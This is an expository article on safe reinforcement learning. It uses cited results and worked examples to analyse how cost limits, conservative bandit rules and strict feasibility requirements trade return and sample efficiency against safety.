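# Whether overly cautious safety constraints can leave learning agents worse off than no teacher

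## What would count as being worse off than with no teacher?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program and sometimes a robot's controller, learns by trial and error how to act. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the position and speed of a car, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, which should be high when the task is going well. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, and an action's effect on the reward may show up only much later.

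A learning agent can do damage by trying things out. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random early in training and could hit people working nearby. Engineers therefore restrain learning agents or give them a teacher. But a restraint also changes the experience an agent learns from, so a restrained agent can end up worse off than the same agent left alone. To tell when that has happened, we need to define some terms and decide what to measure.

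### Policies, return and regret

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions in each situation. It may name one action or give probabilities for several. Return is the total reward the agent collects over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish) or over a lifetime. Because the same policy can meet with good or bad luck, researchers usually compare policies by their expected return:

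J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, E is the average over all the ways an episode could go, and r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum of the rewards. If the next state depends, apart from chance, only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process.

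An agent that always repeats whatever has earned the most reward so far never discovers whether something else earns more, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Exploring lowers its reward in the short run. Regret measures this loss by comparing the reward the agent earns while learning with what it would have earned by following the best allowed policy from the start. If the best allowed policy earns 90 per episode and the agent earns 50, 70 and 85 in its first three episodes, its regret so far is 40 + 20 + 5 = 65.

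### Limits on harm

The obvious way to discourage harm is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Suppose a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. OpenAI points out that a fixed fine may be too small to deter reckless driving if the trips pay well enough. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the accompanying paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, adds that the agent may fail to learn anything if the penalty is too severe. The designer cannot check before training which penalty corresponds to the level of safety they want.

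Their remedy is to take harm out of the reward. Cost is a separate signal that counts harm, and the cost limit is the most of it a policy may incur. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. The resulting problem is a constrained decision process (in full, a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP):

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

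C(π) is the expected total cost, which has the same form as J(π) with costs in place of rewards, and d is the cost limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes a common solution method in which the algorithm maximises reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the fine. The algorithm raises λ while the cost is above d and lowers it while the cost is below. A high λ at the end means the agent is giving up a lot of return to reduce the cost.

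A policy can satisfy a limit on expected cost and still exceed it in some episodes, provided the average over many episodes stays low enough. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of an industrial process with a maximum temperature, which could still overheat in some episodes under such a limit. Where a single violation would wreck the equipment, as with too much torque on a robot's joint, designers want the limit to hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues consider these per-step limits significantly harder to handle.

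A limit can also be tighter than anyone intended. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that many tasks state the limit as a plain sum over the episode, and that the limit must be on the same scale as the cost the algorithm computes. An agent that incurs 0.025 units of cost at each of 1,000 steps has a plain total of 25, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 its discounted total is about 2.5. Someone who calculated a limit of 2.5 on the discounted scale but applied it to the plain sum would allow only a tenth of the harm they meant to.

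An agent has to be more cautious when it does not know how its environment works. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the limit applies to the cost in the true environment, not the agent's estimate of it. If the agent must also respect the limit during training, it has to avoid safe policies that it cannot yet tell apart from unsafe ones. How long this lasts depends partly on the safety margin, which is how far the safest possible policy's cost is below the limit.

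### Filters, baselines and teachers

A cost limit leaves the agent to work out how to comply, whereas a safety filter, or shield, checks each proposed action and replaces or forbids those it classifies as unsafe. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups shields with action masks, which remove options before the agent chooses, and recovery policies, which steer the agent out of danger.

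A baseline policy is a known policy, usually safe but not the best, that the learner can fall back on or be compared against. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes an operator who has a reasonably good policy and wants to improve it by exploration, but only while the expected return stays above a minimum.

Caution can also be built into an agent's objective. García and Fernández repeat an example by Heger in which, leaving aside a small term common to both, one policy has an expected return of 311 and a worst case of 44, while another has an expected return and a worst case of 310. An agent that maximises its worst case chooses the second policy, giving up one point on average to raise the worst outcome by 266. The learning algorithm Heger built on this principle, though, can only lower its estimate of an action's value, so one unlucky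 outcome can reduce that estimate permanently. Gaskett tested the algorithm in 2003 on a simulated cliff walk with random disturbances and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good.

A teacher is any person or program that advises, demonstrates or takes over, and the student is the agent that learns. An adviser suggests actions that the student may be free to ignore. A demonstrator supplies examples to copy. A teacher who takes over replaces the student's action with another, which is called an intervention. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (Taylor, Nissen and colleagues, 2021) lists several aims for teaching, including that the student should learn better than it would without guidance and that a suboptimal teacher should not harm the student's final performance. A teacher can achieve the first aim and fail at the second by speeding up early learning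 but limiting how well the student eventually performs. One possible cause is the imitation gap, the shortfall in performance when a student copies a teacher who acts on information the student cannot see.

The comparison case for all these restraints is the unrestrained learner: the same learning algorithm with no safety constraint, filter or teacher.

### Three ways to lose return

Excessive caution is only one possible reason for a restrained agent to collect less return than an unrestrained learner. Three losses can contribute, and people often confuse them.

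The unavoidable loss is the return that any safe policy must give up. For example, a car that keeps to the speed limit arrives later than one that doesn't, however good its algorithm. The over-tightening loss is the further return lost when the limit is stricter than safety requires, as with a walking-pace limit on an empty motorway. The learning loss is the gap in return between the best policy still allowed and the policy the agent has learned. For example, a car allowed to drive at full speed may still crawl because it had too little practice driving faster.

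The numbers in the following table are invented.

| Policy | Return per episode |
|---|---|
| Best policy with no limit | 100 |
| Best safe policy | 90 |
| Best policy under an over-tight limit | 60 |
| Policy the restrained agent actually learned | 40 |
| Policy of the unrestrained learner after the same experience | 85 |

The restrained agent has an unavoidable loss of 10, an over-tightening loss of 30 and a learning loss of 20, which put it 60 points below the best possible policy. The unrestrained learner has a learning loss of 15, so the restrained agent trails it by only 45. Comparing a restrained agent with the best possible policy would therefore exaggerate the harm from the restraint.

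The split also shows which changes would help. If the designer relaxed the limit to what safety requires and the learning loss stayed at 20, the agent would earn 70. If the agent learned perfectly under the overly tight limit, it would earn 60. Both are below the unrestrained learner's 85. To earn more than 85 while staying safe, the agent would need both the right limit and a learning loss below 5.

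Regret measures only part of this loss. It compares the agent with the best allowed policy, which earns 60 under the over-tight limit, so by the end of training regret grows by 20 per episode. It excludes the other 40 points, which are lost because of the limit itself. A proof that a cautious algorithm has low regret therefore covers only the learning loss, and an agent can have very low regret under a limit that makes it nearly useless.

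In real tasks it is hard to separate the reward lost to safety from the reward lost to poor learning, because nobody knows how much the best safe policy would earn, but the evidence sometimes allows a rough estimate. In 2019 Ray and colleagues trained simulated robots to move through cluttered spaces in 18 environments, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They scaled the results so that PPO, a widely used algorithm, scored 1.0 without the limit. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty for unsafe steps, scored 0.24. Safety cannot account for the whole gap of 0.76, since another algorithm, TRPO-Lagrangian, scored 0.331 under the same limit with slightly smaller violations. On the simplest robot PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.348 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.565, so roughly 0.2 of PPO-Lagrangian's shortfall there came from poor learning. On a four-legged robot PPO-Lagrangian scored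 0.0, although plain PPO had learned to walk. These scores are too old to show what current algorithms achieve, but the same inference works for any benchmark that tests two algorithms under the same limit.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) contains a fairly clear case of over-tightening, in three navigation tasks where the algorithms had to infer the constraint. One of them, RLSF, learned costs far above the true ones and finished with the lowest return and the lowest cost of all the methods. The paper's own method, PbCRL, kept the true cost slightly below the safety threshold and earned a much better return. RLSF's extra caution reduced harm by more than the threshold required. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates the extreme case, where too strong an incentive to avoid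 risk can produce a policy that never reaches its goal.

### The choice of yardstick

In the invented example, the unrestrained learner's final return is 45 points higher, but the restrained agent may learn faster. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009), a survey of how agents reuse experience from one task in another, distinguishes initial performance, final performance, total reward and the time an agent needs to reach a given level. A method can do better on some of these measures and worse on others. Suppose the restrained agent starts from a demonstration and earns 40 per episode from the start, while the unrestrained learner earns nothing for 100 episodes and 85 in each one after that. The restrained agent is ahead in total return through episode 188 and behind after that, so an experimenter who stopped at 150 episodes would report that the restraint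 helped.

The comparison also depends on whose effort is counted. Taylor and Stone observe that researchers may either count earlier learning against a method or leave it out, and the same choice applies to a teacher's time. In a simulated soccer task that Taylor and colleagues cite, three minutes of human guidance saved seven hours of learning, so the guidance was worthwhile even with the teacher's time included. The benefit would be less clear if a person had to watch every step for weeks.

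Harm must be measured in at least two ways, because an agent that is safe once deployed may have crashed many times in training. Ray and colleagues therefore record the cost of the final policy and the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of steps. The rule used to rank agents then settles much of the question before anyone runs an experiment. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that fails the constraint below every agent that satisfies it, so an unrestrained learner that exceeds the limit ranks below a robot that stands still, if standing still is safe. Ranking by return alone has the opposite bias. A cost limit can only remove policies from the set available, so an unrestrained learner with unlimited experience and a perfect algorithm could never do worse than a constrained one.

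A more informative comparison also counts the harm the unrestrained learner does. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) proposes a trade-off ratio, the safety gained per unit of reward lost. In the invented example, suppose the unrestrained learner causes 30 units of harm per episode and the restrained agent causes 5. The restraint then prevents 25 units of harm and loses 45 points of return, a ratio of about 0.56. It is worthwhile if a unit of harm counts for more than 1.8 points. If each unit of harm subtracts 1 point, the unrestrained learner scores 55 and the restrained agent 35. If each unit subtracts 3 points, they score −5 and 25.

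Such a price makes sense only for damage that someone can pay for before carrying on, so it doesn't apply to irreversible mistakes. How long the agent is used also matters, because harm during training happens once, while a shortfall in return recurs in every later episode. A restraint can also pass this test and still be far too cautious. At a price of 3, the restrained agent is better off than the unrestrained learner but earns 50 points less per episode than the best safe policy would.

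## How much does it cost to stay close to a safe default while trying unknown options?

The reward an agent loses by being cautious is easiest to calculate when its actions do not change its situation. In a multi-armed bandit problem, the agent chooses one of several options in each round and receives a random reward whose average depends only on that option. It learns nothing directly about the options it did not choose. A company testing versions of its landing page has roughly this problem, with the income from clicks as the reward.

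Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine such a company, Zonlex, which can never afford to fall more than 10% behind what its current page would have earned. Their model has a default option with mean reward μ₀, K alternatives with unknown means between 0 and 1, and n rounds. At every round t, the agent must satisfy

total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

Here α is the fraction of the default's earnings that the agent may give up, which is 0.1 for Zonlex. The rule counts the mean reward of each chosen option, so bad luck alone cannot break it. The agent has to estimate those means, so the algorithms below satisfy the rule only with high probability.

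The best option earns at least as much as the default, so an agent that knew the best option could choose it in every round without breaking the rule. The rule therefore causes no unavoidable loss and no over-tightening loss. Any return the agent loses because of the rule is learning loss, which regret measures in full.

### Saving up for a trial

Under this rule, the agent has a budget, which is the amount by which its total reward exceeds the required minimum. A round on the default adds μ₀ to the total and (1 − α)μ₀ to the minimum, so the budget grows by αμ₀. A round on a worthless option adds nothing to the total but raises the minimum by the same amount, so the budget shrinks by (1 − α)μ₀.

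With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a default round adds 0.05 to the agent's margin above the safety limit, and a round that earns nothing removes 0.45. The agent therefore needs 9 default rounds before it can risk one trial of an unknown option. With α = 0.01, a default round adds 0.005 and a round that earns nothing removes 0.495, so the agent needs 99 default rounds.

Few options are worthless, but an agent can't rule that out for an option it has never tried. As it tries the option more, the lowest plausible value of the option's mean rises, so the agent needs to build up less budget before trying it again. At α = 0.1, an option with a mean of 0.4 actually uses only 0.05 of the budget per round, which one default round restores. An option with a mean above 0.45 adds to the budget, and one that beats the default adds to it faster than the default does.

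### Two ways to spend the budget

Both algorithms that Wu and colleagues analyse build on UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard bandit method. UCB estimates each option optimistically, at roughly the highest mean reward consistent with the results so far, and chooses the option with the highest estimate. Rarely tried options have high estimates because there is little evidence against them, so UCB tries them until it has more evidence. Its worst-case regret is about √(Kn), ignoring constants and logarithms.

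BudgetFirst, the simpler algorithm, plays the default until the budget could cover UCB's entire worst-case regret, then runs UCB without further checks. Building up that budget takes about √(Kn)/(αμ₀) rounds. If the default is much worse than the best option, the agent loses a substantial amount of reward in each of those rounds, so its worst-case regret is about 1/(αμ₀) times that of UCB, or 20 times when μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1.

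Conservative UCB saves only as much as it needs for the next trial. In each round it finds the option that UCB would choose and calculates what the budget would be after choosing it, using pessimistic estimates for that option and for all earlier trials. If the result is not negative, it goes ahead. Otherwise it plays the default. Its regret is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where L is a factor that grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is UCB's ordinary regret, and the second is the cost of the rule, which Conservative UCB adds to the regret instead of multiplying it.

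The added term stays small because no option can drain the budget for long. UCB stops choosing a poor option after a limited number of trials, on the order of L/Δ² if the option is worse than the best one by Δ. A good option drains the budget only while the agent is still unsure of it, until its pessimistic estimate passes (1 − α)μ₀.

The loss also depends on the default. If the default is almost as good as the best option and the other options are clearly worse, the agent loses little while playing the default and quickly discards the bad options. The bound on the loss is of the same order when the agent has to learn μ₀ as it goes. The result is weaker when an adversary may choose the rewards, because the added term in Wu and colleagues' bound grows with 1/(αμ₀)². They leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this.

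### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Any algorithm that obeys the rule will, for some set of alternatives, have an expected regret of at least the larger of

K/(51.5 αμ₀) and √(Kn)/7.2

with the constants rounded. Apart from constants and logarithms, Conservative UCB's regret is therefore as low as any algorithm can guarantee.

As a rough argument, suppose every alternative is worse than the default by a small amount Δ. To be reasonably sure that a given alternative is not better by Δ, the agent must try it about 1/(4Δ²) times. It loses Δ on each trial, so testing all K alternatives loses about K/(4Δ). But the rule lets the agent lose only αμ₀n in total. If Δ is K/(4αμ₀n), the tests would use up this whole allowance, and if Δ is smaller, they would exceed it. So if one alternative were better by about that much, the agent could easily miss it.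 It would then lose Δ in most rounds, or about K/(4αμ₀) overall, which has the same form as the added term.

The lower bound holds even if the agent has to satisfy the rule only at the end of the last round. Relaxing the rule in earlier rounds therefore does not improve the worst case, although it can help a lot in practice, as it did in the simulation.

### A worked example

With 10,000 rounds, four alternatives and a default with a mean of 0.5, the ordinary regret is √(4 × 10,000) = 200 and the added term is 4/(0.5α) = 8/α, ignoring constants and logarithms.

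| α | Default rounds before one trial | Default rounds BudgetFirst needs | Added term for Conservative UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 800 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 4,000 | 80 |
| 0.04 | 24 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 40,000 | 800 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 400,000 | 8,000 |

The added term overtakes the ordinary regret at about α = 0.04. At that point BudgetFirst would spend all 10,000 rounds building up its budget and never try an unknown option. The last row is only the formula's output, because an agent that always played the default could lose at most 5,000, even if the best option gave a reward of 1 every time. It means the bound no longer guarantees any useful learning within 10,000 rounds.

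Exploration nearly vanishes when α is about 1/n. The total permitted loss, αμ₀n, is then about μ₀, which is what the default earns in one round. With α = 0.0001 in this example, the agent must play the default for 9,999 rounds before it can try an option that might earn nothing. That trial comes in the last round, too late for the agent to use what it learns. A longer run doesn't help if the designer lowers α in proportion.

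A fixed α has a different effect. The permitted loss grows in proportion to n, while the loss from searching for a good option grows much more slowly. At α = 0.1, caution adds about 80 to the regret, ignoring logarithmic factors, over either 10,000 or a million rounds. The ordinary regret rises from 200 to 2,000, so the share due to caution falls from 29% to 4%. In this model, caution with a fixed α delays learning but does not prevent it.

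The simulation in Wu and colleagues' paper is consistent with this. The default had a mean reward of 0.5, one option was better at 0.6, and three were worse at 0.4. Results were averaged over about 4,000 runs for each setting. Over 10,000 rounds, Conservative UCB fell further behind UCB as α approached zero. At α = 0.1, it became nearly as good as UCB as the runs got longer. This was a fairly mild test, since an agent that never left the default would have lost only 0.1 per round compared with the best option.

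Unbalanced MOSS, which satisfies the rule only at the end, performed very well because it could explore early. Even at α = 1, where the rule forbids nothing, the version of Conservative UCB that knew μ₀ did better than the version that didn't. A restrained agent may therefore benefit from information about its default, which can make the restraint look less harmful than it is.

### When options share features

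In the basic bandit problem, trying one option reveals nothing about the others. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) studies options described by features, such as the topic and length of an advertisement, where the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features. The weights are unknown but the same for every option, so each trial helps the agent judge options it has never tried.

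Their algorithm, CLUCB, chooses the most promising option if the rule would hold even under the worst weights consistent with the data, and otherwise follows the baseline. They prove that the number of baseline rounds has an upper limit, which depends on α and the number of features but not on the length of the run. The total reward lost to caution therefore stops growing, at least for a fixed probability of breaking the rule.

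Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, obtain a similar result under a stricter rule. Their agent must keep the reward it has actually received above the minimum with certainty, which suits a firm that must always meet its debts. Before each trial, the agent assumes that the trial will yield no reward, but it adds up its past rewards instead of estimating them pessimistically. In their experiments, it played the default less often and had lower regret than earlier conservative algorithms. Its regret exceeded that of unrestrained learners by an amount that stayed constant as the runs grew longer. Much of the earlier algorithms' extra regret thus came from pessimistic estimates of past rewards rather than from the minimum itself. The method requires a default whose reward is constant or stays within a known range.

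### When actions change the situation

In reinforcement learning, returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that an exploring agent may reach a state the baseline would never have entered. The baseline may earn little from there. For example, a shop that has experimented with tiny orders can't earn its usual income on the day it returns to its usual ordering rule, because its shelves are empty.

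An agent therefore needs to consider what state a trial might leave it in, as well as how much reward it might lose during the trial. Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm, CUCRL2, makes a pessimistic estimate of the return from each policy it has used, including the reward lost by starting in a bad state. It tries a new policy only if the estimated total stays above the required fraction of the baseline's. For tasks that never reset, the number of steps on the baseline can grow in proportion to √T, where T is the total number of steps, but total regret still grows at the same rate as without the rule. If the task restarts after a fixed number of steps, a bad state doesn't carry over into the next episode, and the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

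The result for tasks without resets makes the strong assumption that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows. The bound grows with the longest time this could take. A robot that breaks its arm violates the assumption, so the proof does not show that caution sacrifices little performance where mistakes are irreversible.

In a 70,000-step test on a stock-ordering problem, the best policy earns 0.603 per step and the baseline earns 0.565. CUCRL2's regret at first grew at the same rate as the baseline's. CUCRL2 then alternated between the baseline and new policies, and eventually behaved like UCRL2, the unrestrained algorithm it builds on. This change came sooner with a larger α. UCRL2 learned faster, but it often broke the safety constraint during the first 15,000 steps.

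### When every episode must meet the minimum

The constraints so far let the agent use surplus reward from some rounds to explore in others. That doesn't work when each episode matters by itself, as when a robot must not damage itself while learning to walk. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires every episode's expected return to be at least the baseline's return minus a tolerance κ, so a good episode gives the agent no extra freedom to explore in the next.

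The agent can still explore by departing from the baseline only part of the time. In the EpsMix algorithm, the agent chooses at random before each episode between the baseline and a promising new policy. Suppose the baseline returns 2.5, the minimum is 2.2 and the pessimistic estimate for the new policy is 1.0. The agent can then use the new policy with a probability of 0.2, since 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 2.2. If more data raise the pessimistic estimate to 2.0, the probability can rise to 0.6. The guarantee covers the average over the random choice, so an episode with the new policy may still have an expected return below the minimum.

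Their main algorithm, StepMix, mixes the baseline and the new policy within each episode. Its candidate policies follow the baseline for the first few steps and then switch to the new policy. StepMix finds the earliest switch that is still safe under a pessimistic estimate, then mixes that policy with the one that switches a step earlier. The resulting policy meets the minimum with high probability in every episode.

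Li and colleagues prove that this rule, too, only adds a term to the regret, whereas earlier bounds for limits on a separate cost signal divided the main regret term by the tolerance. The added term does not grow with the number of episodes, but its main part is proportional to Δ₀/κ², where Δ₀ is the baseline's shortfall from the best policy, so halving the tolerance κ can quadruple that part. Li and colleagues compare the added term with a lower bound that Yang and colleagues proved in 2022 for the weaker, cumulative rule, which is proportional to Δ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)). They describe the difference as a constant factor, but that factor is at least 1 + Δ₀/κ, which is 11 when the tolerance is a tenth of the baseline's shortfall. Requiring every episode to meet the minimum may therefore add much more regret than a cumulative rule when the tolerance is small, although nobody has shown that it must.

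In tests with five states, five actions and three-step episodes, StepMix and EpsMix both reached the best policy without falling below the required minimum reward. They followed the baseline at first, and for longer when the minimum was higher. The unrestrained algorithm also reached the best policy but fell below the minimum in early episodes.

Some bandit problems apply the minimum to each individual action. In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), each chosen action must have an expected reward of at least 1 − α times the baseline's. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) describes a rule of this kind as allowing no free exploration. If the options had nothing in common, the rule would permanently forbid any untried option that might be worthless. The agent can learn in these problems because the options share features, so it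 can use permitted actions to find out which others are safe.

### When the delay never ends

A fixed α is not enough to guarantee learning if the agent can't tell how well it is doing. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies an agent that shows a user two items and sees only which one the user prefers. Such comparisons reveal how much better one item is than another but not how good either is. If every item became more appealing by the same amount, the user's choices would stay the same.

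CLUCB's safety test requires a lower estimate of the total reward, and comparisons may never make that estimate precise. Deb and colleagues construct a case in which an agent uses the test unchanged and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even though it knows the baseline's value exactly. They also note that the obvious fallback is to compare the baseline item with itself, but the result is a coin flip that the agent learns nothing from.

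Their solution scores each item by its chance of beating the best one available, which depends only on differences between items. When the agent has to be cautious, it shows the baseline item next to one that will be informative to compare with it. This meets their safety rule, which counts only the better item of each pair, so a user may still see one poor item. The added regret then stops growing with the length of the run, as in the ordinary linear problem.

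In one experiment with 10,000 rounds and α = 0.05, the cautious agent had 1.39 times the regret of the unrestrained one. Always choosing the baseline led to 3.5 times the cautious agent's regret. The unrestrained agent was below the minimum for roughly the first 100 rounds. In a second experiment, with a more general model of preferences and α = 0.02, the cautious agent had 2.69 times the unrestrained agent's regret. The difference disappeared there with a looser rule (α of 0.05 or more).

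Learning can also stall because the permitted loss grows too slowly. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) lets the agent fall behind its baseline by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, this permitted loss is about 9 after 10,000 rounds and 14 after a million, whereas the fractional rule with α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5 would allow 500 and 50,000.

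They prove that such a small allowance can force regret of at least order T/log T after T rounds, which is nearly as bad as not learning at all. The argument behind Wu and colleagues' lower bound gives the same order. If the agent may lose only log T in total, it can't reliably detect an option that is better by K/(4 log T), and missing that option adds about KT/(4 log T) to its regret.

Hu and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the agent gets the experience it needs by following the baseline. In their route-planning example, every road must lie on some route that the baseline sometimes uses, although the baseline may never use the best route. The agent then learns about every road while following the baseline, and its worst-case regret grows only about as fast as √T.

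*SHPRR* (2026) gives the agent a fixed regret budget and never lets it fall back on the baseline, so the agent can recover a loss only by finding options that earn more reward than the baseline.

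## How much more experience does a strict safety limit require?

When the safety limit is a minimum on reward, as in the bandit problems above, an agent can use the reward it has already earned to offset losses from its trials. A constrained decision process measures harm separately, and extra reward cannot make up for exceeding the limit on harm. The agent therefore has to learn from experience how much harm each policy would cause. How much experience it needs depends on how strictly the designer intends the limit to apply.

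### What obeying the limit can mean

Relaxed feasibility is the weakest of the usual requirements. With high probability, the policy the agent outputs at the end of training must have an expected return within a small tolerance ε of the best safe policy's and an expected cost of at most d + ε, where d is the cost limit. Strict feasibility keeps the same requirement on return but limits the expected cost to d.

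Both demands apply only to the policy the agent returns at the end. The agent may break the limit many times in training, which is harmless if it trains in a simulation. A robot that learns on a factory floor needs a stronger guarantee, zero violation throughout learning, which means that every policy it follows from the first episode on must have an expected cost of at most d.

The difficulty of strict feasibility depends on the safety margin, often called the Slater constant and written ζ (zeta):

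ζ = d − (lowest C(π) of any policy π)

Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode. If the safest way to do the task takes 5 unsafe steps, ζ is 20. If the robot has to cross a crowded room and can't avoid 24, ζ is 1.

### The number of episodes

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study an agent that learns by running whole episodes. Their problem has S states, A actions and H steps per episode. Each step yields a reward and a cost between 0 and 1, so an episode's return and cost both lie between 0 and H. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs this many episodes:

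relaxed feasibility: S × A × H³ / ε²

strict feasibility: S × A × H⁵ / (ε² × ζ²)

The agent has to learn the consequences of each of the S × A state-action pairs separately. H is raised to a high power because errors add up over the episode and the environment may behave differently at each step. Halving ε quadruples the number of episodes, because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples.

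The relaxed bound is the same as the worst-case requirement for an unrestrained learner. If small violations are acceptable, then, the limit does not raise the order of experience needed. Strict feasibility multiplies the requirement by H²/ζ². For episodes of 100 steps, the factor is:

| Safety margin ζ | Episodes needed, relative to relaxed feasibility | Guaranteed shortfall after equal training, relative to relaxed feasibility |
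|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 20 | 25 times | 5 times |
| 10 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 1 | 10,000 times | 100 times |

The last column follows from the same formulas with the number of episodes held fixed. Suppose an unrestrained learner has trained long enough to guarantee a return within 0.5 points of the best policy. After the same training, a strict learner with a margin of 1 can guarantee only a return within 50 points of the best safe policy, on a scale that ends at 100. This learning loss is in addition to any return the agent must give up to be safe.

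### Why a small margin demands precise estimates

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) illustrates the problem with two options. When the maximum return is 100 and the cost limit is 50, the profitable option earns 100 and costs 50 + ζ, while the safer option earns 0 and costs 50 − ζ. The best safe policy chooses each option half the time, for a return of 50 and a cost of exactly 50.

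Suppose the agent overestimates the cost of the safer option by 0.1. With ζ = 50, it chooses that option 50.05% of the time and loses 0.05 points of return. With ζ = 1, it chooses the safer option 52.6% of the time and loses 2.6 points. The same error loses about fifty times as much return because the two options differ much less in cost when ζ = 1, so the agent has to give up the higher-return option much more often to remove the same amount of cost.

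If the agent underestimates the cost by 0.1 instead, it chooses the profitable option too often. With ζ = 1, its true cost is then about 50.05, which would be acceptable under relaxed feasibility but not under strict feasibility. The agent can't tell whether its estimate is too high or too low, so under a strict limit it has to allow for a higher cost than it expects and give up some return.

Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm makes this allowance by aiming for a limit of d − Δ, slightly below the real limit d. The agent could meet the lower limit by following the best safe policy but switching to the safest policy with probability Δ/ζ. This mixture has an expected cost of at most d − Δ and gives up at most H × Δ/ζ of return. With Δ = ζε/(2H), the lower limit reduces return by at most ε/2, which leaves another ε/2 for learning loss.

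For H = 100 and ε = 1, the allowance Δ is 0.25 units of cost when ζ is 50 and 0.005 when ζ is 1. The agent must estimate the total cost of an episode to within about Δ. Estimating it 50 times more precisely takes 2,500 times as many episodes, which is the ratio between the first and last rows of the table.

The ratio H/ζ also limits λ, the penalty per unit of cost that many algorithms adjust during training. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025), which studies problems whose states and actions share features, uses an upper bound of 1/(ζ(1 − γ)) on the optimal penalty, where 1/(1 − γ) corresponds to H. With a penalty of 100 points per unit, misjudging the expected cost by 0.01 can change the return by one point.

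Relaxed feasibility avoids this problem because the algorithm can use a looser limit of d + ε/2. If some policy satisfies the real limit, d, then the safest policy is at least ε/2 below the looser limit, even if the true margin is zero.

A designer can also get a strictly safe policy without the extra episodes by lowering the limit by ε and running the relaxed algorithm. The final cost then stays below the real limit, but the lower limit may reduce return by up to εH/ζ. With H = 100, ε = 1 and ζ = 20, the loss is at most 5 points. With ζ = 1 it could be the entire 100, so the guarantee on return is worthless. Both the extra episodes needed in the first approach and the possible loss of return in the second increase as the margin ζ shrinks.

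### Whether a better algorithm could avoid the extra experience

Liu, Li and Yang's bounds describe what one algorithm needs. Vaswani and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm that achieves strict feasibility needs at least on the order of

S × A / ((1 − γ)⁵ × ε² × ζ²)

samples. They prove this for a discounted problem in which the agent has a simulator that can start from any state and action. Liu, Li and Yang translate the result into S × A × H⁵/(ε²ζ²) for episodes of fixed length, which matches their own bound. They argue that it also holds without a simulator, because an agent that has one could always use it to play ordinary episodes. They state the translation from discounted to fixed-length problems without a separate proof.

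The lower bound rests on a family of problems that differ in a single transition probability. An unrestrained learner could ignore the difference because it hardly affects the reward, but it also changes how much the high-reward route counts against the safety limit, and therefore how often the agent may take that route. A learner under a strict limit must detect the difference or risk either breaking the limit or losing more than ε. The safest policy is the same in every problem of the family, so telling the agent that policy in advance would not help.

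These formulas give worst-case orders of growth, and they are poor forecasts for any particular task because most problems are easier than the hardest one of their size. With 10 states, 5 actions, 100 steps and ε = 1, the relaxed formula gives 50 million episodes, and the strict formula with ζ = 1 gives 500 billion. The formulas also assume that an agent learns about each state separately, so they don't cover neural-network agents, which may stop exploring altogether under a tight limit.

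The designer does not need to know ζ beforehand. Vaswani and colleagues show that an agent can estimate it to within a factor of 2 using on the order of S × A/((1 − γ)³ζ²) extra samples. The strict problem already requires at least this order of samples.

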